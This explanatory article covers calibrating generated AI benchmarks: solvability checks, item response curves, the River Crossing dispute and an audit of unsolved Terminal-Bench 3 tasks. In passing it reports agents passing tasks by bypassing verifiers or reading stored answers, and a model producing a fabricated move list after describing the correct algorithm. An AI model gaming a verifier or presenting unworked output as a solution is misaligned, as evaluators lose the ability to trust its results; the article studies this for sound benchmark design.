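# Calibrating the Difficulty of Synthetic AI Benchmarks: Solvable Tasks That Still Separate Models

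## What does calibrating a generated benchmark mean?

A benchmark for language models is a set of questions with a scoring rule, and a model's score is usually the share of questions it answers correctly. People wrote the questions in most well-known benchmarks or collected them from exams. A computer program writes the questions in a synthetic, or generated, benchmark, using a template and a few settings that the designer can adjust. Calibrating such a benchmark means choosing settings that make the scores informative. Each question must have a correct answer that a solver can reach, and strong models must answer more questions correctly than weak ones.

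### From settings to a score

A program called the generator writes the questions, called items, and a second program, the verifier, decides whether an answer to an item is correct. *RLVE* (2025), which trains language models on generated tasks, defines its task environments as these two programs plus a text template. In its sorting example, the generator draws an array of numbers, the template turns the array into a request to sort it, and the verifier checks the reply. A whole number d sets the difficulty level, and a larger d gives a longer array. A number called the seed fixes the random draws, so the same seed and settings reproduce an item exactly, while a new seed gives a new item of the same kind.

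Take an invented ledger task. Six accounts, A to F, start with known balances. A list of d transfers follows, some of them conditional on a balance, and the question asks for the final balance of one account. Here is an item with d = 5:

> A holds 50, B 20, C 40, D 10, E 30 and F 60. Apply the transfers in order. Balances may fall below zero.
>
> 1. Move 15 from A to B.
> 2. If B holds at least 30, move 10 from B to C.
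> 3. Move 5 from E to F.
> 4. If C holds less than 45, move 20 from C to D.
> 5. Move 25 from C to A.
>
> What is the final balance of C?

The first transfer brings B to 35, so the second goes ahead and raises C to 50. C is then too high for the fourth to go ahead. The fifth takes 25 from C, leaving 25, which is the answer. A solver who overlooks the first transfer would keep B at 20, reject the second transfer, allow the fourth, and end with C at −5. The third transfer is irrelevant because it moves money between E and F, and nothing later depends on either. The generator has two settings, d and the number of the d transfers that are irrelevant (here, one).

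Researchers use tasks much like this. Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, compared single agents with chains of agents on a ledger-reconciliation task of 20, 50 and 100 steps, and scored the final balance among other things. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) introduced StateBench, which is even more similar. Its variables go through 8 to 64,000 assignments, and the model must give or pick out their final state.

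Scoring can be almost mechanical. *NOLLI* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) presents an English–Korean benchmark of 7,500 generated puzzles. Its verifier extracts the final answer from a model's reply, standardizes spacing and number formats, and accepts the answer only if it matches the stored one. The pass rate is the share of attempts the verifier accepts.

One reason to generate questions rather than use existing exams is that a fixed set of questions can leak into training data, after which a high score may reflect memory. A generator can always supply items that no model has seen. It can also compute the answers with little extra work, and its settings can be used to adjust difficulty. *REASONING GYM* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) provides more than 100 generators with settings such as the number of nodes in a graph or the degree of a polynomial. However, two models are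 harder to compare when they are tested on different items. *ArgGYM* (2026), a benchmark of reasoning in which new information can overturn a conclusion, therefore uses a fixed set of 1,440 items for reported scores and keeps newly generated ones separate for training.

### Solvable items, separated models

An item is solvable if its information determines an answer and the verifier accepts that answer. Items written by a program can fail this test. In *Reasoning Core*, Sileo, Lacombe and Kachler (2026) audited their own 50 generators and several other collections, and found subtle mismatches between what the generator computed, what the text stated, what answer the program stored and what the scorer accepted. In the ledger, the template might print "more than 30" where the code tests for "at least 30". A model that reads the item correctly can then fail it whenever B holds exactly 30. Designers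 guard against such faults by using independent solvers and by running reference solutions through the verifier.

Separation is a different property. In this invented example, five models, ordered from weakest to strongest, each attempt 100 ledger items at three settings.

| Setting | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Model 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| d = 400 | 0% | 1% | 0% | 2% | 1% |
| d = 2 | 98% | 99% | 100% | 99% | 100% |
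| d = 40 | 12% | 30% | 50% | 68% | 86% |

Every item behind this table is solvable, and a ten-line program that applies the transfers would score 100% on each row. But the first row lies at the floor, the range of scores near what guessing would earn, and the second lies at the ceiling, the range near the maximum. In both ranges the scores no longer distinguish the models. These are the same five models throughout, as far apart in ability in the first row as in the third. (A difference of one or two items in a hundred is well within luck; there are proper statistics for deciding how large a gap has to be.)

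So solvable items need not separate models, and a benchmark can also separate models when many of its items are unsolvable. Suppose a bug gives half of the d = 40 items a wrong stored answer, that it affects easy and hard items equally, and that no model gives one of the wrong stored answers by chance. The expected scores drop to 6, 15, 25, 34 and 43%. The five models are still in the right order with clear gaps between them, so a designer who looked only at the spread would not notice that half of the items are impossible and that a perfect solver would score 50%.

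*Scaling the Scaling Logic* (2026), which uses AI agents to write the task generators, identifies two opposite risks. The tasks can turn into trivial patterns (difficulty collapse) or become unsolvable (complexity explosion).

A benchmark's floor depends on the chance level, the score that pure guessing would earn. For the ledger, chance is close to zero because the answer could be any of a great many numbers. Chance is higher when an item has few possible answers. The Kinship puzzles of Choi and colleagues offer 26 candidate answers, which puts chance at 3.8%, and the multiple-choice form of StateBench offers five, which puts it at 20%. Wolfe notes in *The Anatomy of an LLM Benchmark* that about 35% of the tasks in BIG-Bench Hard, a widely used reasoning benchmark, have only two possible outputs. Chance on those tasks is about 50%, so a score of 52% is a floor score. Top reasoning models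 later reached the ceiling of BIG-Bench Hard, scoring near 100% by early 2025.

Floors in real benchmarks look much like the invented one. Choi and colleagues tested 15 models, three of which scored 0.9%, 1.5% and 2.0% overall, and excluded those three from the comparisons between English and Korean. A model that solves almost nothing in either language cannot show a gap between them.

### The item response curve

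Psychometrics, the statistics of human testing, describes separation one item at a time. For each item it draws a curve, with the test-taker's ability along the bottom and the probability of solving the item up the side. On a useful item the curve starts near zero for weak test-takers, climbs somewhere in the middle and levels off near one. This is the item response curve. Its common two-parameter form, which Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, trace to work by Lord in 1952 and Birnbaum in 1968, is

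P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(ability − b)))

Here b is the item's difficulty, the ability at which P is one half, and a is its discrimination, which sets how steeply P rises around that point. Ability has no natural unit, so statisticians typically use a scale where an average model is near 0. They estimate ability, a and b together from a large table of which models solved which items.

Suppose an invented ledger item has b = 1 and a = 1.5, and a model of ability 2 attempts it. Then a(ability − b) = 1.5, exp(−1.5) is about 0.223, and P = 1/1.223, or about 0.82. For a weaker model of ability 0, the same formula gives 0.18, so the item separates the two by about 64 percentage points. If a is lowered to 0.3, the probabilities become 0.57 and 0.43, only about 15 points apart. The item's difficulty, b, hasn't changed, but the item is much less useful for telling these two models apart. If a is 1.5 again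 but b is raised to 6, both models fail almost every time (the stronger one succeeds about once in 400 attempts). The steep curve doesn't help here because it is steep only near ability 6, far above both models.

In the limiting case, every model passes an item or every model fails it, and the item gives no information about differences within the group. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues therefore removed such items before fitting this curve to the answers of up to 192 models in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026).

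A benchmark can therefore have an average score far from both floor and ceiling and still fail to separate models. If the d = 400 and d = 2 items from the table above are mixed in equal parts, all five invented models score between 49 and 50.5%. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) describes the same problem in tracking one model over time. The model may improve substantially in a range of difficulty where the benchmark has few or no items, and its score will barely move.

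### Difficulty of the item, difficulty for the model

Designers easily confuse two kinds of difficulty. Structural difficulty is a property of the item itself, such as its size or the number of steps in its solution. The ledger's d is an example, and it can be read from the generator's settings before running a model. Behavioural difficulty is a measured pass rate, such as Model 3 solving half of the items at d = 40, which can't be found by inspecting the transfers.

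An item's size is often a tolerable proxy for its difficulty, but not always. Choi and colleagues sorted items into Easy, Medium and Hard tiers by the accuracy of one reference model, Gemini 3 Flash. An obvious measure of size grew with difficulty in 8 of their 15 puzzle types. It did not grow in the other 7, and in two of those it shrank. The Kinship puzzles ask for the Korean word for a relative at the end of a chain of relations. From the Easy tier to the Hard tier, the chain shortened from 4–5 links to 2–3, yet accuracy fell from 77% to 31%. The number of irrelevant lines of dialogue rose from 15 to 112, so distraction is a likely cause. But the Hard tier also had more close relatives whose Korean names differ subtly, so we can't tell from this comparison how much each factor contributed. In the Time puzzles, which ask for calendar dates, items stayed the same length across tiers, but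 accuracy still fell from 77% to 19% as more of them required unaided conversions in the traditional 60-day cycle.

One could reply that these cases discredit only size as a measure, since distractors and extra conversions are also features of the item and a better structural measure would count them. StateBench gives this reply some support. It holds the number of variables and the positions of the assignments fixed and varies only the kind of update. The frontier models tested, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, did well when each update set a variable to a given value. When updates depended on the current values, such as adding 5 to x or swapping x and y, the models fell to chance somewhere between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) of input. A ledger transfer is an update of this harder kind, so d alone would be a poor guide to how the ledger compares in difficulty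 with a task of plain assignments.

But pass rates also change when a problem's structure stays the same. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) replaced the meaningful names in block-stacking problems, step by step, with uninformative ones. The possible moves and shortest solutions did not change, but a language model's share of valid plans fell from 67.5% with no renaming to 40.0% with everything renamed. This is only one planning domain, but StateBench shows a similar effect. Small models scored close to the ceiling on the simplest sequences in one text format and close to chance on the same sequences written as operations on spreadsheet cells. Counting steps could not have predicted these differences, so a designer has to run models on an item to know how hard it is for them.

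### Zero-shot, one-shot and few-shot

A pass rate therefore belongs to an item, a model and a prompt together. One part of the prompt has standard names, which count the solved examples placed before the question. A zero-shot prompt has an instruction and no examples. With the invented ledger cut down to two accounts, it could read:

> Apply the transfers in order and give the final balance as a number.
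>
> A holds 10, B holds 5. If A holds at least 8, move 3 from A to B. Balance of B:

A one-shot prompt adds a single solved instance, known as an in-context example:

> Apply the transfers in order and give the final balance as a number.
>
> A holds 7, B holds 2. Move 4 from A to B. Balance of B: 6
>
> A holds 10, B holds 5. If A holds at least 8, move 3 from A to B. Balance of B:

A few-shot prompt has several:

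> Apply the transfers in order and give the final balance as a number.
>
> A holds 7, B holds 2. Move 4 from A to B. Balance of B: 6
>
> A holds 9, B holds 1. Move 2 from A to B. Balance of B: 3
>
> A holds 4, B holds 8. If A holds at least 5, move 1 from A to B. Balance of B: 8
>
> A holds 10, B holds 5. If A holds at least 8, move 3 from A to B. Balance of B:

The correct reply is 8 in all three cases.

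These definitions go back to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3. Machine learning researchers already used the term "few-shot learning", but the paper used it specifically for a setting in which the examples appear only in the prompt and the model's weights never change. Its few-shot runs typically used 10 to 100 examples, as many as would fit into a window of 2,048 tokens. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, GPT-3 scored 64.3% zero-shot, 68.0% one-shot and 71.2% few-shot. A benchmark result therefore means little without knowing which condition produced it.

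Brown and colleagues also wrote that the zero-shot condition is in some cases "unfairly hard", because even a person may not be able to tell what form the answer should take without an example. A model that answers the zero-shot prompt above with "B now has eight" does the arithmetic correctly, but a verifier that accepts only digits will mark it wrong.

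## How can a designer show that a generated task has a solution?

A score of zero looks the same whether a task is very hard or impossible. To rule out impossibility, a designer needs evidence that a solution exists, that a solver can work it out from the prompt and any files or tools provided, and that the solver can do so within the benchmark's limits on tokens, time and tools.

The invented ledger can fail on any of these. It can fail on the first if the task is reversed, so that the item gives starting and final balances and asks for a list of transfers that leads from one to the other. Suppose A, B and C start with 50, 20 and 40 and should end with 30, 30 and 60. The starting balances total 110 and the final ones 120. Transfers only move money between accounts, so no list can work, even with a complete prompt and an enormous budget.

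For the second, suppose a bug in the template drops C's starting balance from the text of the five-transfer item whose answer was 25. The solution still exists, because the generator's data gives C a balance of 40, and five lines of arithmetic would reach the answer. But nobody can learn that balance from the prompt. If C had started with 50, it would have ended with 35, and if it had started with 20, with −15.

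For the third, an item could list 10,000 transfers, require the balance of C after each one, and limit the reply to 64,000 tokens without tools. The prompt determines the whole answer, but writing it would take 100,000 tokens at an assumed ten tokens per line.

A solver who finds the answer within the limits also shows that the answer exists and that the prompt gives enough information to find it. Most kinds of evidence that are easier to get show only that the answer exists.

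### Starting from the answer

The easiest way to guarantee a solution is to choose it first and build the item around it. For the reversed ledger, the generator could draw two transfers, 10 from A to B and 10 from A to C, apply them to balances of 50, 20 and 40, and print only the starting balances and the final ones, 30, 30 and 50. A solution exists as long as the code that applies transfers is correct.

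The planted solution need not be the only one. Moving 20 from A to B and then 10 from B to C leads to the same balances. A verifier that compares replies with the stored list would mark this answer wrong, while one that replays the submitted transfers would accept both. A planted solution also doesn't show that the prompt gives a solver enough information.

In *A Matter of TASTE*, Keren, Calderon and colleagues (2026) generate tasks in which an AI agent serves customers of, say, an airline by calling software tools. They start with a sequence of tool calls, and a language model then writes the customer's story and the database records to fit. An automatic check confirms that the sequence runs but, as they point out, this does not establish that the customer's instructions contain enough information. They therefore have an agent attempt each task with hints. The hints are the correct calls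 in shuffled order, with some of the arguments blanked out. The agent must reconstruct the plan and get the missing values by talking to a simulated customer. If it fails, they regenerate the task, and after repeated failures they replace the whole sequence. A success is good evidence that the information is available, but weaker evidence than a success without hints, since the hints show which tools to use.

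*How to Get Your LLM to Generate Challenging Problems for Evaluation* (Patel, Reddy and Bahdanau, 2025) presents CHASE, a framework designed to generate problems that are hard even for the model that writes them. CHASE starts from an easy problem with a known answer and makes it harder one step at a time, checking each step. If the model instead invented a hard problem and then solved it to get the answer, the benchmark could contain only problems that the model already solves.

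A program can build a long word problem by adding one checked step at a time. Suppose the answer to the starting problem is that Jack has 4 pens. The generating model writes a continuation that uses this number without stating it, such as "Jill has three times as many pens as Jack has now. How many does she have?" The program stores the answer, 12. Several other models then solve the new step by itself, as a short problem of the kind they are good at. If any of them disagrees with the stored answer, the program discards the step and tries again from the last good problem. Otherwise, it joins the two texts and keeps only the last question, so a solver must first work out how many pens Jack has. The joined problem becomes the starting point for another continuation. A designer could extend a ledger in the same way, adding one transfer at a time and checking each new balance.

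CHASE also covers programming and questions about long documents. For programming, a model writes small helper functions and then a larger function that calls several of them. The larger function is the answer, and the pipeline runs it against test code that implements the same logic independently. The pipeline also gives a second model the problem statement and the relevant helpers, and tests whether that model can write an equivalent function. This check would expose a problem statement that leaves out a requirement. For the document questions, the pipeline writes the answer first and spreads its points over several documents. A second model then searches the irrelevant material for anything that belongs in the answer, since an overlooked point would make the stored answer incomplete.

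The best of 15 models scored around 40–60% on the three benchmarks, so models can check the individual steps of problems that they often fail to solve as a whole. But errors add up over a chain. If 1% of accepted steps were wrong, about 8% of eight-step problems would have a wrong answer. The checking models may also make the same mistake as the model that wrote the step, in which case their agreement is weak evidence that the step is correct. And since the filter removes any step that a checking model gets wrong, nearly all the difficulty of the word problems has to come from the length of the chain.

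### Searching for every solution

An exact solver is a program that finds every solution of an item or proves that none exists. For the ordinary ledger, it only has to apply the transfers, which lead to just one balance. The reversed ledger requires a search. With three accounts and amounts of 10 to 50 in steps of ten, there are 30 possible transfers and so 900 lists of two, and the solver can try them all. If it finds no valid list, the designer throws the item away. If it finds exactly one, the answer is unique. Once it finds two, it can stop, and the designer must either make the verifier accept every valid list or add a condition that excludes all but one.

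Only an exhaustive search or a mathematical proof can show that an item is impossible. If people, models or the designer's own program fail to solve it, they may have missed a solution. But an exhaustive search can take too much computation. There are about 590 trillion possible lists of ten transfers, so for long lists the solver needs a more efficient method than trying every one.

A solver can also correctly solve a different task from the one in the prompt. If it reads the generator's internal data, it will find C's starting balance there and report a unique answer, even though the prompt omits the balance. Having the solver read the printed text is safer. It is safer still if someone other than the generator's author writes the solver, so that one misunderstanding doesn't end up in both programs.

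### The River Crossing dispute

The best-known failure to check that tasks have solutions is in *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025). The Apple researchers tested reasoning models, which write a long chain of reasoning before they answer, on four puzzles of adjustable size. On each puzzle, accuracy fell to zero beyond a certain size. The researchers called this a collapse and inferred that the models had fundamental limits.

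In one of the puzzles, River Crossing, N actors and their N agents must cross a river in a boat that holds k people and cannot travel empty. No actor may be with another actor's agent, on a bank or in the boat, unless their own agent is also there. The model must list who is in the boat on every trip. A simulator replays the list, and a single illegal trip fails the whole answer. The boat held two people when there were two or three pairs, and three people when there were more.

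This is the old puzzle of the jealous husbands with new characters. Efimova (2018), in *River Crossing Problems*, traces it to a collection by the medieval scholar Alcuin. With a boat for two, three couples can cross in 11 one-way trips, but four couples cannot cross at all. Pressman and Singmaster (2016), in *The jealous husbands and The missionaries and cannibals*, recount that the mathematician Tartaglia offered a solution for four couples and that Bachet later pointed out the error.

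A boat for three can carry at most five pairs across. Whenever there are agents on both banks, every actor must be with their own agent, so every pair is complete. The first trip that leaves agents on both banks brings at most three agents across, so the far bank then has at most three complete pairs. One person rowing back alone would break up a pair, so a whole pair returns, leaving at most two. (If all the agents return instead, the attempt starts over.) Each later round trip can take only one pair over and bring one back, because a second pair would need a fourth seat. So when the boat sets out with the last agents, at most two other agents are on the far bank. The boat holds at most three more, so there can be at most five pairs.

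With four seats, any number of pairs can cross, because two pairs can go over and one can come back, so each round trip moves one more pair across.

Every item with six or more pairs and a boat for three is therefore impossible, but Shojaee and colleagues scored the models' answers to such items as failures. (One version of their appendix mentions the boat for three only for up to five pairs, but the main text gives it for all larger numbers.) Their simulator was right to reject those answers, since no legal ones existed. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar validator, which checks the boat's capacity, the passengers' positions and the safety rule at every step. Such a program catches invalid plans that sound right, but it can't show that no plan would pass. An exact solver could have shown this, because six pairs and a boat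 can be arranged on two banks in 2^13, or 8,192, ways, and a computer can search them all in well under a second.

Many readers learned of the mistake from a comment that Alex Lawsen wrote with the model Claude Opus 4, but the comment is a poor source. Lawsen said it was a joke filled with errors, according to the news site The Decoder. In *beware general claims about generalizable reasoning*, Chan (2025), who reproduced part of the Apple work, also found faults in the comment, including an apparently false claim about the computational complexity of one of the other puzzles. The point about six pairs still holds because it follows from the rules of the puzzle.

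In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues limited their River Crossing analysis to fewer than six pairs. They replied that the collapse had already begun at three pairs, where a solution of 11 trips exists. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the models they tested, went wrong on that puzzle as early as the fourth trip, although it could make 31 correct moves in another puzzle. The impossible items should never have counted, but the reply is fair because they don't explain the failures on the solvable ones.

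Those failures may not reveal a general limit. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test with a different model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, using almost the same prompts and running only solvable items, ten times each. The model had little trouble with two or three pairs in a boat for two. So the three-pair item is solvable, and it separated two models of the same year. Wording may also have affected the results. Chan found that models did much better on three pairs when the prompt used one of the puzzle's traditional names, which suggests that they partly remembered the solution.

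Gemini 2.5 Pro also solved items with 100 pairs and a boat for four. This is less impressive than it sounds, because repeating the two-trip pattern above takes 100 pairs across in 197 trips. The model struggled most with four and especially five pairs and a boat for three. Five is the most pairs that a boat for three can get across, so there is almost no room for a wrong choice. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues explain the difficulty differently, claiming that items with more than five pairs and a boat for three become easier again because they have more solutions. This contradicts their own solvability condition, and they tested no such items.

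### Room to write the answer

Another of the Apple puzzles, the Tower of Hanoi, always has a solution, but the solution can be too long to write out. The player must move a stack of n discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, using a third peg and never placing a larger disc on a smaller one. The player moves the top n − 1 discs to the third peg, moves the largest disc to its destination, and then moves the others back on top of it. Each extra disc therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, so n discs take 2^n − 1 moves, or 32,767 for 15 discs.

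Shojaee and colleagues asked for the full list of Tower of Hanoi moves and allowed Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the DeepSeek models at most 64,000 tokens. Even at two tokens per move, a 15-disc solution would exceed that limit, at 65,534 tokens, and each move in the required format has three numbers plus punctuation. At a more realistic ten tokens per move, 12 discs need about 41,000 tokens and 13 need about 82,000. The instructions also asked models to include complete lists of moves in their reasoning, so a model that obeyed would have reached the limit sooner. The researchers removed the results for more than 12 discs from the revised version of the paper.

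The token limit explains only part of the collapse. Models began to fail at around eight discs, where the list has 255 moves and fits easily within the limit, and the first wrong move typically came near move 50. To test whether the limit was responsible, Dellibarda Varela and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, giving it the current position each time. It still failed consistently from about eight discs. A score of zero at eight discs is therefore evidence about the model, whereas any model with that token budget would have scored zero at 15 discs.

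Between those sizes, failures had yet another cause. When Chan reproduced the test with nine or more discs, Claude 3.7 Sonnet would say that the list was too long to produce by hand, describe the correct algorithm, and then fill in a wrong list without working it out. The limit allowed the full answer for nine discs, which has 511 moves, but the model didn't attempt it. The score is zero either way, so a designer has to read the replies to find this out.

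A designer can catch the budget problem before running any model by counting the tokens in a correct answer. One remedy is to ask for a short program that prints the moves, which frontier models could already write in 2025. But that tests whether a model knows the procedure rather than whether it can carry out a long one without error. The ledger task asks for a single balance, so the answer stays short at any d, though the reasoning that leads to it may still exceed the token budget.

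### Reference solutions and what they know

A reference solution is the designer's own solution to an item. Running it through the verifier shows whether the verifier accepts at least one answer. For example, a ledger verifier that stores "25.0" and compares text would reject "25", so a reference solution that returns "25" would expose the error.

A natural second control is an empty submission, which the verifier should reject. Suppose the generator of the reversed ledger draws a transfer of 10 from A to B followed by 10 from B to A. The final balances equal the starting ones, so a verifier that replays the submitted transfers will accept an empty list, and a model that does nothing will pass. Together the two controls show that the verifier can both accept and reject submissions, but not that it accepts every correct answer or rejects every wrong one. A program can run both controls on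 every item and should rerun them after each change, because a repair that closes a loophole can also make a task impossible. This warning comes from *Good Benchmarks* (Bercovich, 2026), a guide based on work on Terminal Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks for AI agents.

A less obvious problem is that the reference solution may use information the solver never receives. If the ledger item omits C's starting balance, the designer's program can still load the generator's data, find the 40 there, and return 25. The verifier accepts 25 and rejects an empty reply, so both controls pass, but nobody who has only the prompt can solve the item.

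Bercovich calls this privileged information and says a typical sign is a solution that states the answer without deriving it, such as a solution to an encryption task that already contains the key. A verifier can have the same fault if it depends on an unstated assumption that only the task's author knows. Bercovich compares this to inventing a cipher that looks simple but cannot be broken, because only its inventor knows the answer it was built around.

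It is easy to write a cipher task that can't be solved from the information given. Suppose an author shifts the letters of CAT forward by 14, 23 and 2 places to get QXV, then asks for the original word. Shifts of 13, 9 and 15 also turn DOG into QXV, and every other three-letter word has its own set of shifts that does the same, so a solver can't tell from QXV alone which word was encoded. The task looks easy to the author because the author's program contains the right shifts and decodes the message every time.

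According to Bercovich, many unfair tasks arise when an author starts with a prompt that works and removes pieces of it until models fail. The task may then be impossible rather than harder, because nobody has shown that a solver can reconstruct the missing pieces from the rest. The remedy is to restrict the reference solution to what the solver gets. If the task is to repair a faulty computer system, the solution should run commands to find the fault, as an engineer would, before fixing it. For the ledger, the reference solution should read the balances from the printed prompt, so it would stop with an error at the missing balance of C.

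### Solves by people and by models

A person who works from the prompt alone would also notice the missing balance. Human solvers are good at finding such gaps, and Bercovich wants someone who could solve each task to review it. But a person may silently fill in a convention that the designer shares and the prompt omits, such as that balances can fall below zero. Solving a task with pen and paper over an afternoon also doesn't show whether a model can solve it within 64,000 tokens. People can check only a small sample of a generated benchmark. If someone solves 50 randomly chosen items and finds no fault, up to about 6% of all the items could still be broken (at 95% confidence).

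One legitimate pass by any model, under the same conditions as the benchmark, is evidence for all three claims, because the model found an accepted answer from the prompt and within the limits. The model need not be the one under test or succeed often.

But a pass shows that a task has a solution only if the model solved it legitimately, and a score alone can't establish this. On an item with five answer options, ten models that guess at random have an 89% chance of producing at least one pass. A lucky guess is very unlikely on the ledger task, but a model might find the stored answer in a file or exploit a bug in the verifier. It may also have memorized the answer. Chan saw Claude models give the correct River Crossing answer after their reasoning had failed to reach it. Designers should therefore read the transcript of a pass before they rely on it.

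Even a legitimate pass shows only that one item has a solution. If a model solves the ledger at d = 5, that doesn't show that an item with 10,000 transfers is solvable, or even another item at d = 5 where the template prints a different conditional. A designer also can't require a pass for every item, because the benchmark would then contain only tasks that current models can already do. For items that no model passes, the designer has to rely on solvers, reference solutions and people, and on a closer audit of the failures.

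## If every model fails a task, is it hard or broken?

A model that fails a task a few times may still be able to solve it. Suppose its true pass rate on the task is p and its attempts are independent. The chance that it fails n times in a row is then (1 − p)^n. With a pass rate of 10%, for example, ten straight failures happen about 35% of the time. The upper 95% bound on the pass rate is the value of p at which n straight failures would have only a 5% chance:

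(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. After 30 failures, the pass rate could still be as high as about 10%, and lowering that bound to 1% takes 300 failures.

*What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?* (Lue Chee Lip, Moraski and colleagues, 2026) describes a task called iron-codex that AI agents attempted 33 times without a pass. The formula gives an upper bound of roughly 9% on the pass rate. But it assumes the 33 runs are identical trials, and runs by different agents are not. As an invented example, suppose a weak agent with no chance of success made 30 of the runs, and a strong agent that succeeds 60% of the time made the other three. The strong agent would fail all three about 6% of the time. The 9% bound holds for the average pass rate over the 33 runs, which is 5.5% here. But a designer wants to know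 about the strong agent, and three failures are compatible with any pass rate up to 63%.

Failures can also have a common cause. All 18 attempts at another task, pipeline-tied-weights, ended in an infrastructure failure before the agent had done any substantive work. The formula would give a bound of about 17%, but these runs don't measure what the agents can do.

Even a very large number of failures can't show that a task is broken, because a very hard task also has a pass rate near zero. In a generated benchmark, however, the designer can compare an item with similar ones made at the same settings. If a model solves half of the invented ledger items at d = 40 but fails one of them 33 times, the chance of that on a typical item is about one in 8.6 billion. The designer should suspect the stored answer first, though the item may have an unusual feature that makes it hard. At d = 400, where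 the model solves about 1% of items, 33 straight failures have a 72% chance and are no reason for suspicion. The comparison fails if a bug affects every item at a setting, because there are no sound items to compare with.

### The unsolved tasks of Terminal-Bench 3

For tasks that people write one by one, a designer needs other evidence. Lue Chee Lip and colleagues audited the production record of Terminal-Bench 3, a benchmark of command-line tasks. The record includes 639 scored tasks and 28,801 trials. About 21,200 trials were ordinary attempts by agents. Most of the rest were controls: runs of the task author's reference solution, empty submissions, and runs where the prompt told the agent to pass by any available route. The researchers call a pass in an ordinary attempt an honest pass, and 125 tasks had none.

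They put these 125 tasks through a series of checks and labelled each task by the first check that applied.

| Check, in order | Label | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| The reference solution fails | Broken reference solution | 14 |
| Infrastructure failures make up at least half of the ordinary failures | Infrastructure-limited | 8 |
| Strict evidence shows that a submission can pass by bypassing the verifier | Passable only by a bypass | 4 |
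| The reference solution passes in every recorded run | Certified-unsolved candidate | 78 |
| None of the above | Uncertified | 21 |

So 47 of the 125 zeros don't count as evidence that a task is beyond the agents. The researchers found a specific fault in 26 of those 47 tasks. The other 21 have no recorded working reference solution, but they may be fine.

The cut-off for infrastructure failures is somewhat arbitrary, but moving it to nearby values changed the labels of only one to three tasks. The researchers counted a bypass only if a surviving file or other artefact defeats the check when the verifier runs. They did not count a suspicious gap in scores, so they may have missed some bypasses. Some decisions about individual trials depended on a panel of language-model judges, whose majority agreed with human labels on 41 of 53 contested trials.

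"Certified" is a weak label here. For 53 of the 78 candidates, the reference solution has only one recorded run, and a solution that passes once may fail the next time if the environment is unreliable. Requiring at least two runs reduces the count to 25. Even then, as Lue Chee Lip and colleagues stress, the label shows only that the verifier accepts one solution in one setup. The verifier might still reject other correct solutions, and the agents might have failed at something other than the part of the task that was meant to be hard. The median failed attempt at iron-codex used about 275,000 output tokens, so the agents did work on the task, but an agent can use that many tokens installing software.

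The checks also don't establish that the instructions contain enough information. A task whose reference solution relies on privileged information would get through all of them. Reviewers had already rejected many ambiguous proposals, and the rejected ones show how little the pass rate helps in finding them. Tasks that reviewers turned down as ambiguous or underspecified had an average pass rate of 17%, tasks with broken or unpredictable setups 18%, and tasks that were too hard or had an overly narrow verifier 10%. (A language model assigned the reasons by reading the review threads once, so the categories are rough.)

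Lue Chee Lip and colleagues propose an experiment that could distinguish tasks with missing information from tasks that are hard, though they have not run it. The experimenter would keep the agent, budget and environment fixed and add hints to the prompt one at a time. If a small hint reliably let the agent succeed, the original prompt may have lacked necessary information. If agents needed most of the solution spelled out, the task would more likely be hard.

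### An upper limit on the curve

Running controls and reading transcripts takes work for each task. With thousands of questions and many models, it is less work to look at which models fail each question. Strong models should do better than weak ones on a sound question, so a question that strong models keep missing is suspicious.

The item response curve from the first section can't represent such a question well, because its upper end is fixed at 1. A sufficiently able model always succeeds. The four-parameter version, which Barton and Lord introduced in 1981, has adjustable limits at both ends:

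P = c + (d − c) / (1 + exp(−a(ability − b)))

The lower limit, c, is the success rate of very weak models, often the rate of lucky guesses. The upper limit, d, is the success rate of an arbitrarily strong model. (This d is not the ledger's number of transfers.) If c is 0 and d is 0.1, even the best possible model matches the stored answer only 10% of the time. If d is below c, the curve falls as ability rises.

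A wrong answer key can produce this kind of falling curve. Suppose a yes-or-no version of the five-transfer ledger item asks whether C ends with more than 20. C ends with 25, but a bug has stored "no" as the correct answer. Twelve weak models guess, and the verifier marks the six that say "no" correct. Twelve strong models work out the balance and all say "yes", so the verifier marks them all wrong.

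One can now fit the curve twice, with d = 1 and with d = 0, and compare the average logarithm of the probability that each fit assigns to the models' actual results. Values closer to zero are better. With d = 0, the curve can start at 50% for the weak models and drop to zero for the strong ones, which gives about −0.35. With d = 1, the curve can't fall, so the best fit is a nearly flat line at the overall rate of 25%, which gives about −0.56. The fit with d = 0 is better by about 0.2, so the item goes on a list for review. Without the bug, all twelve strong models would have scored, and the fit with d = 1 would have been better by the same margin. If all 24 models had guessed, both fits would be flat and neither would be better.

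In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) collected 114 models' answers to 20,986 items from seven benchmarks. They removed items whose most common answer was tied or invalid, and items to which all the generative models gave the same answer, then applied this comparison to the remaining 19,164. Most items ask which of two or more responses to a prompt is best, and the others are multiple-choice questions in mathematics and science. They first estimated the models' abilities from items on which success broadly followed the overall ranking, so that wrong answer keys would not distort the scale. They then held the abilities fixed and fitted each item separately. Comparing a fit with d set to 0 against one with d set to 1 worked better than estimating d freely. Most of the free estimates were near one extreme or the other, which made the items hard to rank,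 and the free fit sometimes settled on a poor solution. It gave one mislabelled item a d of 0.73, although 0 clearly fitted better than 1 in the forced comparison.

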